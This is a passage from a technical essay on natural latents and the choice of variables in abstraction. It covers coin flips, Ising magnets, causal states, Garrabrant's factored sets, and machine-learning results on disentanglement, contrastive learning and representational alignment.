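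Weak redundancy also fails for the exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips, a latent that seems safer than the bias. The total and any 999 flips together determine the last flip. The flips are therefore dependent given the total, with a mediation error of nearly 5 bits, and any 999 flips leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the total. The bias doesn't have this problem because it is too uncertain to reveal any single flip. Rounding the total would restore that uncertainty, which is part of why a rounded total works as a latent.

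### Computing a latent instead of guessing one

So far, each example has tested a given candidate, such as the bias. *Resampling* produces a candidate from the distribution alone. It draws a new value for every observable at once, each from its distribution given the original values of all the others, and takes the list of new values as the latent. With three groups of 500 die rolls, for instance, one infers a distribution over the bias from the second and third groups, draws a bias from it, and uses that bias to simulate a new first group. Doing the same for the other two groups completes the list. The new rolls still carry information about the bias but none of the chance details of the old ones.

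Wentworth and Lorell proved a guarantee for three or more observables, using the stochastic form of redundancy. If some latent has mediation error ε₁ and redundancy error ε₂, the resampled latent's mediation and redundancy errors are both at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂. So if the resampled latent has a large error, no latent can have small mediation and redundancy errors. The invalid step in their later proof used a different construction, which resampled a latent over two observables.

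They tried this on 24 measurements of one normally distributed quantity, each with an independent error whose standard deviation was half that of the quantity.

| Error | The quantity itself | The resampled latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 bits |
| Strong redundancy (any one measurement) | 2.139 bits | 2.131 bits |
| Weak redundancy (any 23 measurements) | 0.030 bits | 0.030 bits |

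Resampling did about as well as the quantity that generated the data. The outcome also depends heavily on the form of redundancy, since the same latent does very well by the weak standard and poorly by the strong one. Putting the measurements into two groups of 12 would lower the strong error to 0.49 bits, close to the half-bit limit that also applies to the coin.

The resampled latent doesn't need to be rounded by hand, because the noise in the observables blurs it to about the right precision. But it is itself random, so it offers only the weaker guarantee of translation that comes with stochastic latents. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests another way to search data for stochastic latents, by looking for three variables that each mediate between the other two and then computing the deterministic constraint between them. Both methods take the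 observables as given.

### A grid of small magnets

Flips of one coin are related only through its bias, but most parts of a physical system also affect their neighbours directly. The *Ising model*, a standard simplified model of a magnet, is a large square grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. If the coupling between neighbours is weak, magnets far apart are almost independent. Above a critical coupling strength, most of the magnets end up pointing the same way.

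That majority direction is the obvious candidate for a latent. If the coupling is 13 per cent above the critical strength, the model's exact solution gives each magnet a 0.96 probability of pointing the majority way, so observing one magnet leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the majority direction. The mediation error is much larger. Given the majority direction, a magnet still provides about 0.022 bits of information about its neighbour. A grid of a million magnets can be divided into 500,000 non-overlapping pairs of neighbours, so the total mediation error is more than 11,000 bits, while the latent itself contains one bit.

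Larger observables with gaps between them fix both problems. The majority direction in a block of several hundred magnets almost always matches the direction of the whole grid. The influence of one block on another, beyond what the grid's direction explains, fades roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The grid's direction is therefore an approximate natural latent over distant blocks. The exact size and position of the blocks don't matter, provided the blocks and gaps are large compared with the distance over which direct influence fades. That distance depends on the physical coupling between magnets, so the modeller doesn't choose it.

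When the coupling is below its critical strength, distant blocks are nearly independent and the natural latent is a constant. Once the coupling passes that strength, the latent becomes the majority direction. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as the defining feature of a phase change, in which the quantity one should compute from each block changes, as well as its value. Similarly, when a gas freezes into a rigid block, its pieces come to share a position and an orientation. No modeller chose these changes, so they don't count against the definition.

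At the critical strength, no gap is wide enough. The correlation between two magnets falls only inversely with the fourth root of the distance, so a tenfold reduction requires 10,000 times the distance. The choice of blocks matters most there, because no natural length separates near from far.

Even well away from any transition, two sensible groupings can give different latents. Suppose a movable piston separates gas in one cylinder from a different gas in another. At equilibrium the pressures are equal, but the temperatures may differ. The natural latent for chunks of gas within the first cylinder is its pressure and temperature, while for one chunk from each cylinder it is only the pressure. The two answers are at least compatible, since the first latent includes the second.

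### No single atom shows that something is a dog

The animal scans from the last section, divided into tiny cubes, are a harder case because no single cube gives even a noisy estimate of the species. The reader who raised that example also described a machine designed atom by atom. The position of one arm might fit either collecting material or travelling fast, so there may be no small part that reveals what the machine is doing.

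Wentworth accepted the objection and said he and Lorell were actively working on it. He wrote that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions, because nobody can recognise a dog from one atom. Weak redundancy is too loose, since people can still recognise a dog when far more than one of its atoms is missing.

Wentworth suggested that if most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of an animal's atoms reveal that it is a dog, then the distribution of the atoms given "dog" may have to factorise in some simple way, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. The simple version fails, he explained, because exclusive or can hide a bit M among 100 variables so that any two of them reveal it but no single one does. For each pair, someone flips a coin and gives one variable the result and the other the exclusive or of that result and M. Each variable then holds 99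 bits, one for each partner. The same method works for any 20 of 1,000 variables, but each variable then needs about 10^40 bits. Wentworth therefore hoped that a reasonable limit on the size of the variables would make the idea work.

The limit would have to be strict, because Adi Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography since 1979, achieves the same result with about 10 bits per variable. It uses a random polynomial of degree 19, over a finite number system, with the secret as its value at zero, and gives each of the 1,000 variables the polynomial's value at a different point. Any 20 of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while 19 leave every secret equally possible. But the secret explains almost none of the dependence among the variables. Given the secret and any 19 variables, the other 981 are fixed, so the mediation error is nearly 9,800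 bits.

In this example the whole curve works better than the secret, because any 20 variables determine the curve and the curve determines all the variables. Redundancy over small samples is also enough for the uniqueness theorem, because any two samples that don't overlap can serve as X1 and X2. The remaining difficulty for "dog" is mediation. Two samples of cubes from one scan also share the animal's posture, size and coat, which keep the samples dependent even given that the animal is a dog. A natural latent over the two samples would have to include all of these features.

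Grouping the data by time instead of place can remove the posture. The reader who raised the problem suggested using a video and treating each frame as an observable, since every frame shows that the animal is a dog. If the frames are far enough apart, the posture in one gives little information about the posture in another, but the frames still share this dog's size and coat. The reader found this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how the atoms at one moment make up a dog.

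To remove the individual's features as well, Wentworth and Lorell take each observable to be a set of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, because a single dog may be unusual, for example in having three legs. They choose the dogs at random, since a set of greyhounds and a set of dachshunds would give different estimates of what dogs are like. Any two large random sets give nearly the same latent. But someone who wants the general concept "dog", rather than a particular dog or its current posture, has to compare sets of dogs, and must already have some way to tell which animals are dogs.

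## Can the choice of variables be justified independently?

Wentworth and Lorell accept that defining "dog" by comparing sets of dogs is circular, but they reply that every clustering method is circular in this way and that it does little harm. A standard algorithm starts with a guess about what dogs are like, uses the guess to decide which animals are dogs, works out from those animals what dogs are like, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Each step needs the result of the other, but together they are like two different equations in two unknowns, which usually have only a few solutions.

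The algorithm also needs a list of features to compare. Wentworth and Lorell propose looking for clusters that stay stable when the features change. For example, dogs form much the same cluster whether one sorts animals by their genomes or by their faces, fur and barking. A reader objected that anyone who thinks to measure fur and barking already knows a good deal about dogs, so the argument only replaces the choice of objects with a choice of properties.

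### Which latents survive most divisions?

For natural latents, the stability rule would be to prefer those that remain natural latents under the most ways of dividing the system into variables. We can test this on three fair bits, S, N1 and N2. Combining them by exclusive or gives seven different two-bit variables, not counting renamings, such as (S, N1) and (S⊕N1, N2). Any two of these variables together determine all three bits and share exactly one exclusive-or combination of the bits, which is their natural latent. For example, S is the natural latent of any two of (S, N1), (S, N2) and (S, N1⊕N2). Each of the seven combinations is the natural latent of exactly three of the 21 pairs, so all seven tie. If we allow all 35 ways to split the eight outcomes in half, each is the natural latent of 18 pairs, so they still tie.

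A tie may be the right answer here, since nothing in the probabilities distinguishes the bits. But counting also goes wrong when there is an obvious answer. Suppose a picture has 1,000 one-bit pixels, of which 500 show the colour of the same bike, S, and the other 500 are independent noise. If someone sorts the pixels into two groups at random, S is the natural latent unless all 500 colour pixels land in one group, which has a probability of 2^(−499). If someone instead uses exclusive or to recombine the pixels at random into two 500-bit variables, the natural latent contains about 498 bits, nearly all of them scrambled noise. The picture has only 501 bits of entropy, so each variable's 500 random combinations determine almost all of it. With a probability of at least 3/4, S isn't a function of that latent.

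There are vastly more ways to recombine the pixels than to sort them, so if every division counts equally, the bike's colour fails the stability test for most divisions. "Most" therefore needs a weighting over divisions. A weighting that keeps pixels whole gives the sensible answer, but it already assumes that pixels are the basic variables. A weighting that favours short descriptions again depends on the choice of language. Stability is still useful because it replaces the choice of one particular pair of observables with the much less delicate choice of a list of basic variables.

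### Do the laws of physics pick out the parts?

As far as anyone knows, physical interactions are local, so one place affects another only through the places in between. This is a reason to count regions of space, but not arbitrary recombinations of variables, as real parts of the world. The Topos Institute slides build locality into the definition by giving each variable a set of "nearby" variables and counting only the information that is relevant beyond them.

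If the three bits have specific locations, locality can give a reason to choose some of them over others as variables. In the art project, one sheet of paper is X1 and the other is X2. The variable (N1, N2), which combines Alice's purple lines with Bob's, doesn't describe either sheet. Alice could make her purple lines part of what the two places share by posting a copy next to Bob's drawing, but that would require physically changing the world.

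This leaves open where the regions begin and end, though the grid of magnets showed that this matters little except near a transition. A bigger problem is that physicists don't always use regions. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics Wallace (2024) considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. Describing its roughly 10^24 atoms takes six numbers per atom, while describing the fluid takes a few smooth functions such as density and temperature. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to some of the lowest-frequency Fourier modes of the particles' distribution. A Fourier mode is a wave pattern that extends across the whole box, so these modes all occupy the same space. Physicists have good reasons to single them out, but those reasons are based on how the modes change over time rather than where they are. Wallace adds that physicists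 generally expect space and time to emerge from something deeper, in which case locality isn't the starting point either.

Locality only indirectly justifies the choice of variables for a species. Dogs resemble one another because they inherited copies of the same DNA, and every step in that copying was local. But a region of space may contain half a dog and part of a fence, whereas the concept "dog" came from observables that were large sets of dogs from many places. One could instead use lines of descent as the parts, since each is a connected path through space and time. However, the dogs' line joins the wolves' and then the cats' if it is traced back far enough, so someone has to decide where to stop.

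A country's laws are even further from physics. Wentworth and Lorell argue that they are natural abstractions even though people invent them. Many citizens, police officers and courts act on the same laws, so the laws are redundant over all of them. Nobody can change the laws just by thinking about the same data differently. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters that manufacturers could merge by building many vehicles in between. This is a good answer to the objection that invented concepts are arbitrary. It does less to justify the observables, because the law itself partly determines which buildings are courts. Wentworth and Lorell also check only redundancy and not mediation, because mediation for something so abstract usually requires conditioning on many lower-level facts.

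### What do agents who communicate already share?

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on only one pair of observables and its probabilities. Two agents who communicate must share something, if only the messages, and people who talk about dogs can usually look at some of the same dogs. So for agents in contact with each other, the search for uniquely correct variables may be unnecessary.

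They do need two observables, though. When Alice used X1 and X2 and Bob used Y1 and Y2, they already shared one, because X1 = (S, N1) and Y1 = (N1, S) are the same two bits in a different order. Their latents, S and N1, were still independent. If each also learns to use the other's second variable, they have three observables between them:

(S, N1), (S, N2) and (N1, N2).

No single variable is a natural latent over all three, but each pair has one (S, N1 or N2). Condensation would keep these three bits as separate latents, so Alice and Bob would have the same list of concepts and neither would have to give one up.

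Suppose Alice has seen only firs and Bob has seen only acacias. Alice's concept "tree" includes everything that firs share, and Bob's includes everything that acacias share. If they then visit a forest with both, the individual trees have no natural latent, because two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work suggested treating the kinds themselves (fir, acacia, elm) as the observables, so that "tree" is what all the kinds have in common. To reach that concept together, Alice and Bob have to sort the trees in the same way, in addition to seeing the same forest.

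Shared access also does not apply to concepts that an agent forms from private observations. It explains why people who live and talk together can understand each other, but it gives much weaker support to the prediction that minds with no contact will arrive at the same concepts.

### Past and future as the two observables

Almost any observer can divide what it records into everything up to now and everything afterwards. *Computational mechanics*, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since 1989, builds its abstractions on this division. It groups two pasts together if they imply the same probabilities for the future:

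past ~ past′ if and only if P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

Each group of pasts is a *causal state*. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* uses causal states to examine whether thermodynamic macrostates, such as "this pressure and this volume", belong to the physical system or to the observer. Causal states keep all the information that the past gives about the future. Any grouping of pasts that does this either matches the causal states or divides them further, apart from cases with probability zero.

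A causal state mediates between past and future, and the past determines it. For it to be a natural latent, the future must also determine it. The redundancy error is H(state | future). Since I(past; future) = H(state) − H(state | future), this error equals the causal state's entropy minus the mutual information between past and future. The causal state is an exact natural latent when the error is zero.

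For example, a marker sits on a wheel with four positions, numbered 0 to 3 in a circle. At every tick it moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise, with equal probability. It therefore alternates between even and odd positions, and the rest of its movement is random. The table shows what four observers with long records would find.

| What the observer records | Pattern in the record | Causal states | Entropy |
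|---|---|---|---|
| exact position | a random walk | even, odd | 1 bit |
| even or odd | strict alternation | even, odd | 1 bit |
| whether the marker is at 0 | never "yes" twice running | even, odd | 1 bit |
| whether it is at 0 or 1, or at 2 or 3 | fair coin flips | only one | 0 |

The first three observers agree, and their causal state is an exact natural latent between past and future. The third can't always tell from the current reading whether the position is even or odd, but can work it out from the last time the marker was at 0. Like the second, the fourth observer records one bit per tick and splits the wheel into equal halves, but its past readings don't help predict the next one, because from any position the next step is equally likely to land in either half.

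Changing the coarse-graining can also produce an unrelated abstraction, rather than no abstraction. Suppose the marker starts at a random position from 0 to 3, then jumps back and forth between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. If we record only whether its position is even or odd, the record alternates, and its causal state is whether the current position is even or odd. If we record only which half the marker is in, the record never changes, and its causal state is that half. Each causal state contains one bit, and neither gives information about the other.

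Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence, writing that "different causal states are induced by different measurement partitions". But they argue that only the starting point is subjective, and that the system's dynamics then correct a poor choice of measurements. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields it was exposed to before. An observer who records only the current field has to keep track of that history, but one who also records the magnetisation does not. Measurements can also be too detailed. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, and turning a rod end to end makes no difference. An observer who recorded the direction as an arrow would find that which way it pointed was random, and could treat opposite arrows as the same without losing predictive power.

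These corrections improve predictions of whatever the observer set out to measure. They would not lead the fourth observer of the wheel to record even and odd positions, because fair coin flips give no sign that anything is missing. The timing of measurements also matters. Shalizi and Moore point out that measuring the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year would reveal nothing about next year's values.

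Recording everything doesn't avoid the choice of variables. The exact state of a gas contains everything that can be known about its future, so grouping pasts by what they predict hardly simplifies the description. For a cubic centimetre of argon, Shalizi and Moore put the entropy of the exact state at 6.6 × 10^20 bits. They suggest judging a description by its *predictive efficiency*, the mutual information between past and future divided by the entropy of the causal state. At steps of a nanosecond, the exact state scores 0.5. The internal energy of the same gas has an entropy of 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 carry over to the next millisecond, so it scores 0.87. In terms of natural latents, 13 per cent of the information in the energy can't be recovered from the future, compared with 50 per cent of the information in the exact state.

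This gives a reason to prefer the energy without referring to anyone's interests. But many descriptions can score well, and the scores depend on the time step. Shalizi and Moore note that the energy would score almost 1 at the shorter step, and the exact state almost 0 at the longer one. They conclude that descriptions at different levels coexist because they are used to answer different questions.

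### Deriving the variables from the probabilities

All these proposals start with some measurements or parts. A more ambitious approach is to find the variables themselves. Judea Pearl's widely used methods for inferring causes from data start with a list of variables, and Garrabrant points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) how much that list contributes. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant starts with only a finite set of outcomes and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a possible variable.

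Pearl's diagrams can't represent all these variables together, because many are functions of others. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of measurements, their average, and a third variable that equals the average plus noise. Once either the list or the average is known, the other gives no further information about the third variable, but the two together are informative about it. No diagram of Pearl's kind captures exactly this pattern. An exact natural latent Λ that carries some information fits the same pattern, with X1 as the list, Λ as the average and X2 as the third variable.

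Garrabrant uses *factorisations* in place of diagrams. A factorisation is a set of variables that work like coordinates, in that every combination of their values picks out exactly one outcome. Four outcomes have four factorisations, of which three consist of two yes-or-no variables and one is trivial, with a single variable that names the outcome. The eight outcomes of three bits have 1,681 factorisations. Of these, 840 have three yes-or-no variables, another 840 have one variable with two values and one with four, and the last is trivial. Sixteen outcomes have about 182 billion factorisations.

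Given a factorisation, each variable has a *history*, the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the factors are S, N1 and N2, the history of S is S alone, and the history of S⊕N1 is S and N1. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. The factors are meant to be separate sources of randomness. If they become known one at a time, in any order, a variable is never settled later than one whose history includes its own.

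Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This separates independence that comes from the structure from independence that holds only for particular probabilities. For example, S and S⊕N1 are independent if N1 is a fair bit, but not if N1 is 1 with a probability of 51 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues use nearly the same example, but they make the first coin unfair, which doesn't break the independence unless the other coin is also unfair.

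### How independence can reveal an order in time

Suppose X is 1 with 70 per cent probability, and Y is a copy of X with a 10 per cent chance of error. Let V record whether X and Y differ. An observer who doesn't know how the data arose can still find that X and V are independent. If this independence is not a coincidence, the order follows in three steps.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of V.
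2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in the history of X is in the history of V. The history of Y therefore contains the whole history of X.
3. By the same argument with X and V exchanged, the history of Y also contains the history of V, which isn't empty because V varies. So Y has at least one factor that X lacks, and X comes before Y.

The reverse order fails because Y and V are dependent. X and Y differ in 4.5 per cent of the cases where Y is 1 and in 21 per cent of those where Y is 0. The conclusion holds in every model in which X and V are orthogonal, including models with hidden factors, so the observer doesn't have to choose a particular model.

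This reasoning fails if X is a fair bit, because V is then independent of both X and Y, as in the earlier example of two bits that disagree one time in ten. If both independences were structural, V would have no history and would therefore be constant. At least one must be a coincidence, but we can't tell which from the probabilities.

### Do the probabilities determine the factors?

A probability distribution generally doesn't determine the choice of variables. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with one factor and may have many others. In the extreme case of three fair bits, the eight outcomes are equally likely, so the factors are independent in all 1,681 factorisations of the set of outcomes, and the distribution rules out none of them.

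Unequal probabilities help a lot. If S, N1 and N2 are still independent but equal 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, only five factorisations have independent factors. One consists of the three bits, three merge two of the bits into one factor, and the last is trivial. The three-bit factorisation is the single most detailed one, so we can recover S, N1 and N2 from an unlabelled list of the eight probabilities. Counting divisions could not do this for the fair bits.

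But independent factors share no information, so someone still has to group them into overlapping observables before there is anything to abstract. If every observable has to consist of whole factors, only S, N1 and N2 remain of the seven candidates for a shared bit. Choosing among them requires further information, such as which bits exist in which places.

The set of outcomes is already a coarse-graining. If an instrument can't distinguish two of the eight outcomes, it records only seven, and because seven is prime, a set of that size has only the trivial factorisation. Garrabrant therefore looks for models in which a larger factored set lies behind the recorded outcomes. These models can restore the three bits, but they also allow more alternatives.

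### Does usefulness decide?

Perhaps variables are justified by their usefulness to whoever uses them, and looking for independent grounds is a mistake. The reader who objected to Wentworth's choice of features also suggested that an abstraction matters because of what it allows someone to do. For example, someone who pushes one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, without having to move each atom separately. The word "stop" is useful in a different way, because other people respond to it.

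Wallace defends a related principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, large-scale objects are patterns in smaller things, and a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. Fluids are real by this standard, because nobody could in practice calculate how water flows by following its atoms.

Wallace himself gives the best reply to basing the choice of variables on usefulness. Under suitable conditions, a small part of the information about the atoms approximately obeys the equations of fluid flow, without reference to the rest. He regards this as a mathematical fact, not a pragmatic one. Usefulness comes in afterwards, when people put the mathematics into words. They can treat density as basic and derive mass from it, or the reverse, without changing the equations. Likewise, the parts of a gear move together when one tooth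 is pushed, whether or not anyone wants to turn it.

This reply is strongest where a self-contained set of equations exists. Nobody has derived such equations for dogs or laws, as physicists have for the flow of water. Wallace hesitates to extend his account to other sciences because nothing physicists study is nearly as complex as a bacterium.

Usefulness can break ties. An agent who sees S and N1 should remember S if it earns money by predicting (S, N2), and N1 if it earns money by predicting (N1, N2). But the choice then depends on the agent's goals, which gives little reason to expect different minds to agree. Some information, such as where the walls are, plausibly helps with almost any goal, but "almost any goal" needs a weighting over goals, just as "most divisions" needed a weighting over divisions. An agent who was equally likely to have to predict any of the 21 pairs of variables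 would find all seven bits equally useful.

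## What have trained models shown about the two conditions?

The proofs show which latents meet the two conditions, but not whether a learning system would find them. Machine-learning researchers have studied a related question by training neural networks on images or text and checking whether the networks recover known factors. Most of this work tests independence and redundancy separately. It begins with a negative result about independence.

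### Independent latents are not unique

A *disentangled representation* describes each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size or position, with its own number. In the 2010s many researchers hoped that a network could learn one from unlabelled images by looking for statistically independent latents. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that independence alone is not enough. For any two or more independent continuous latents, there are infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, each of which mixes all the original latents.

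1. Replace each latent with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each percentile into a Gaussian variable with a variance of 1.
3. Rotate the axes so that every new coordinate depends on every old one. Independent Gaussians with equal variances stay independent under any rotation.
4. Undo the first two steps.

Suppose an object's size and position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a particular image has size 0.8 and position 0.3. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the new latents are 0.59 and 0.83. Increasing only the size to 0.9 changes both new latents, to 0.70 and 0.90. A model that used the new latents could generate the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled images would reveal which pair is size and position.

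Unequal probabilities helped recover the three biased bits from an unlabelled list of outcomes, but they don't help with continuous latents, because the first two steps turn every distribution into the same Gaussian.

This result is compatible with the uniqueness of natural latents. The old latents taken together determine the new ones and vice versa, so the two sets are isomorphic. But independence doesn't determine how to divide that information into separate concepts. Condensation allowed a similar choice in the example of the three towns, where Bob could replace "rain" with "rain that is typical for the season".

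Locatello and his colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six strengths of the pressure towards independence and 50 random starting points. The method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. The method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Measuring this separation requires knowing the true factors, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without them. Settings that did well on one data set and measure beat randomly chosen settings only 55 per cent of the time on a different data set and measure.

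### What several views have in common

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers responded by giving networks several views of the same scene, which brings in something like redundancy. In von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, the views x and x̃ have exactly the same *content* but may differ in *style*. A network called an encoder, g, learns to minimise

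E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small when the encoder gives nearly the same output for both views, so minimising it favours redundant information. The second rewards high-entropy outputs, which stops the encoder from producing a constant output. The researchers proved that if each view determines its content and style, and the encoder minimises this expression perfectly, its output is an invertible function of the content, and is therefore the largest redundant variable, up to relabelling.

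The proof doesn't require mediation. In the accompanying simulations, the second view's style was a random variation on the first's, so the views remained dependent given the content. The content was therefore redundant but not a natural latent.

In four simulated settings, each with five content variables and five style variables, the encoder's output explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variation in the content. Under the theorem, the output could be any smooth, reversible function of the content. But in the most complex setting, a linear function of the output explained 98 per cent of the variation in the content, so the content was much easier to extract than the theorem guarantees.

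The team then rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and dragons, and made pairs of views by altering each image in different ways. The table shows how well the encoder's output predicted four properties, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Guessing the kind of object would score about 0.14.

| Alteration | Kind of object | Object's position | Object's hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
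| changing the colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cropping to a small area | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| both of these | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The encoder learned different abstractions from the same original images depending on how they were altered. With cropping alone it learned the background hue, and with cropping and colour changes it learned the kind of object. People usually choose alterations that they expect to preserve what matters, which von Kügelgen and his colleagues describe as arguably a weak form of supervision.

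The second and third rows also show that training may miss the largest redundant variable. Changing a crop's colours cannot add information about the object, so the plain crops must already have contained enough evidence to identify the object. The encoder didn't use that evidence when the background hue was enough to match the views. The theorem assumes perfect minimisation, which training didn't achieve here.

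Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extended the theory to any number of views that each depend on only some of the latents. In a medical example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan the damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample an infection. Their main illustration has six latents and four views:

| View | Latents it depends on |
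|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share latents 1, 2, 3 and 5. The first three views share latents 1, 2 and 3, and all four share only latents 1 and 2. Yao and colleagues proved that training can recover the block of latents that each group of views shares, up to a smooth invertible map. Like condensation, their method assigns information to the group of variables that share it, but it has a training procedure, which Eisenstat's theory lacks. The method needs only one encoder per view, although its training objective has a term for every group of two or more views.

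"Content" and "style" are relative to a particular group of views. Latent 3, for example, is content for views 1 and 2 but style for all four views together. The theorem requires shared latents to be exactly the same in each view. If each view contained its own small error in every shared latent, the theorem would no longer apply, much as Gács and Körner's common information drops to zero when two matching bits can disagree.

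### When contrastive training favours mediation

The standard way to train such encoders is *contrastive learning*. The encoder sees one view of an image and has to identify the other view of the same image among several candidates. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, measure how much an encoder T loses by

I(X1;X2) − I(T(X1);X2),

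where X1 and X2 are the two views. Because T(X1) is a function of X1, this difference equals I(X1;X2|T(X1)), the mediation error of the encoder's output. They showed that minimising the contrastive loss yields an encoder for which this error is small, provided that there are enough training pairs and the network can represent a good enough encoder.

They also bounded the error on later tasks by a multiple of the square root of this loss, plus a term for how much the alterations change the correct answer. For instance, an encoder trained on images with altered colours may recognise bikes well but be poor at telling red ones from blue ones.

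A small loss isn't enough to identify an abstraction, since an encoder that copies all of X1 loses nothing. Minimising the loss can also conflict with redundancy. For the two bits that disagree one time in ten, an encoder must keep its whole bit to have no mediation error, but must discard it to always give the same output for both views. Von Kügelgen and his colleagues attribute the success of contrastive learning to the redundant content it finds, while Lin and Mei attribute it to the dependence it preserves. These explanations lead to the same abstraction only if the shared content also mediates between the views.

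### Comparing classes instead of views

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proved that comparing two classes of observations can separate the concepts unique to one class from the rest. Comparing zebras with horses, for example, could separate stripes from the features both animals share. If the classes vary enough, the method recovers every concept that depends on class and identifies which concepts go with which classes. Also assuming sparsity extends the result to concepts that don't depend on class.

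This result does not assume a particular type of concept or a particular formula linking concepts to data, as many earlier results did. The differences between classes provide the information that Locatello and colleagues showed independence alone does not. But the observations must already be sorted into classes. If someone had sorted the photographs by day of the week instead of by species, comparing the classes would give no basis for singling out stripes. The choice of classes matters here much as the choice of observables does for natural latents.

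### How many bits does a language model leave open?

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much uncertainty about a concept remains given a language model's *representation*, the list of numbers the model computes from a piece of text. They used 27 pairs of contrasting concepts, such as male and female, English and French, or a verb and its past tense. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the representation which of the two applied. They calculated the entropy of the probe's predictions, which can be at most 1 bit.

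| Pythia model | Typical remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.1 to 0.3 bits, with a few concepts higher |
| 1.4 billion parameters | mostly below 0.15 bits |
| 2.8 billion parameters | mostly below 0.15 bits |

These figures resemble the redundancy error H(Λ|X1), with the concept as Λ and the representation as X1, but they measure the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy. A probe that was always 99 per cent confident would give a figure of 0.08 bits even if it were wrong a tenth of the time, when the true uncertainty could be as high as 0.47 bits. The larger models also have longer representations, which give a linear probe more ways to separate a limited set of examples. This could make the probe more confident even if the models contained no more information about the concepts.

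Low uncertainty is also unsurprising in one respect, because a representation that identifies a word determines every property of that word, however arbitrary. It is more interesting that a linear probe could recover these properties, since the proofs about natural latents do not guarantee that a concept will be easy to extract.

Redundancy would require at least one more observable. Suppose the observables were two sentences from the same document. Either one would usually be enough to tell whether the document was in English or French, so the language would be redundant. But the second sentence would give little information about whether a particular noun in the first was plural. Both concepts could have low uncertainty in Liu and colleagues' test, but only the language would meet the redundancy condition over the two sentences.

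To extract concepts without labels, Liu and colleagues rely on their main theorem. It shows that under several assumptions, including that the text almost determines the concepts, a model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. Many ways of unmixing it fit equally well, so the method needs more than the two conditions to separate the concepts. Liu and colleagues add the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once, though they say it is unclear whether real models meet the conditions for a unique answer. The method does find useful features, whose correlation with the probes' estimates was about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for the same job.

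### Do separately trained networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the claim that separately trained networks converge on similar internal representations. If true, this suggests that different learners can find the same abstractions. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied when such alignment occurs. They counted two representations as aligned if examples close together in one tend to be close together in the other.

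Their simplest case can be solved exactly. Two linear networks learn the same rule from separate sets of noisy examples. Let SNR be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, and let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input variables. For large networks, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and

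ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With 200 input variables, these formulas give the following correlations.

| Training examples | Signal equal to noise | Signal ten times noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Less noise always increases agreement, but more data can reduce it. Agreement is lowest near the *interpolation threshold*, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including its noise. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data. They also found that networks that predicted new data better did not necessarily agree more.

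The linear case has the structure of a natural latent. If each set of training examples is an observable, the rule mediates between the sets exactly, and larger, cleaner sets determine it more precisely. The rule is therefore more redundant across sets of 190 examples than across sets of 100, even though the trained networks agree less with 190. This means agreement between networks isn't a reliable measure of redundancy.

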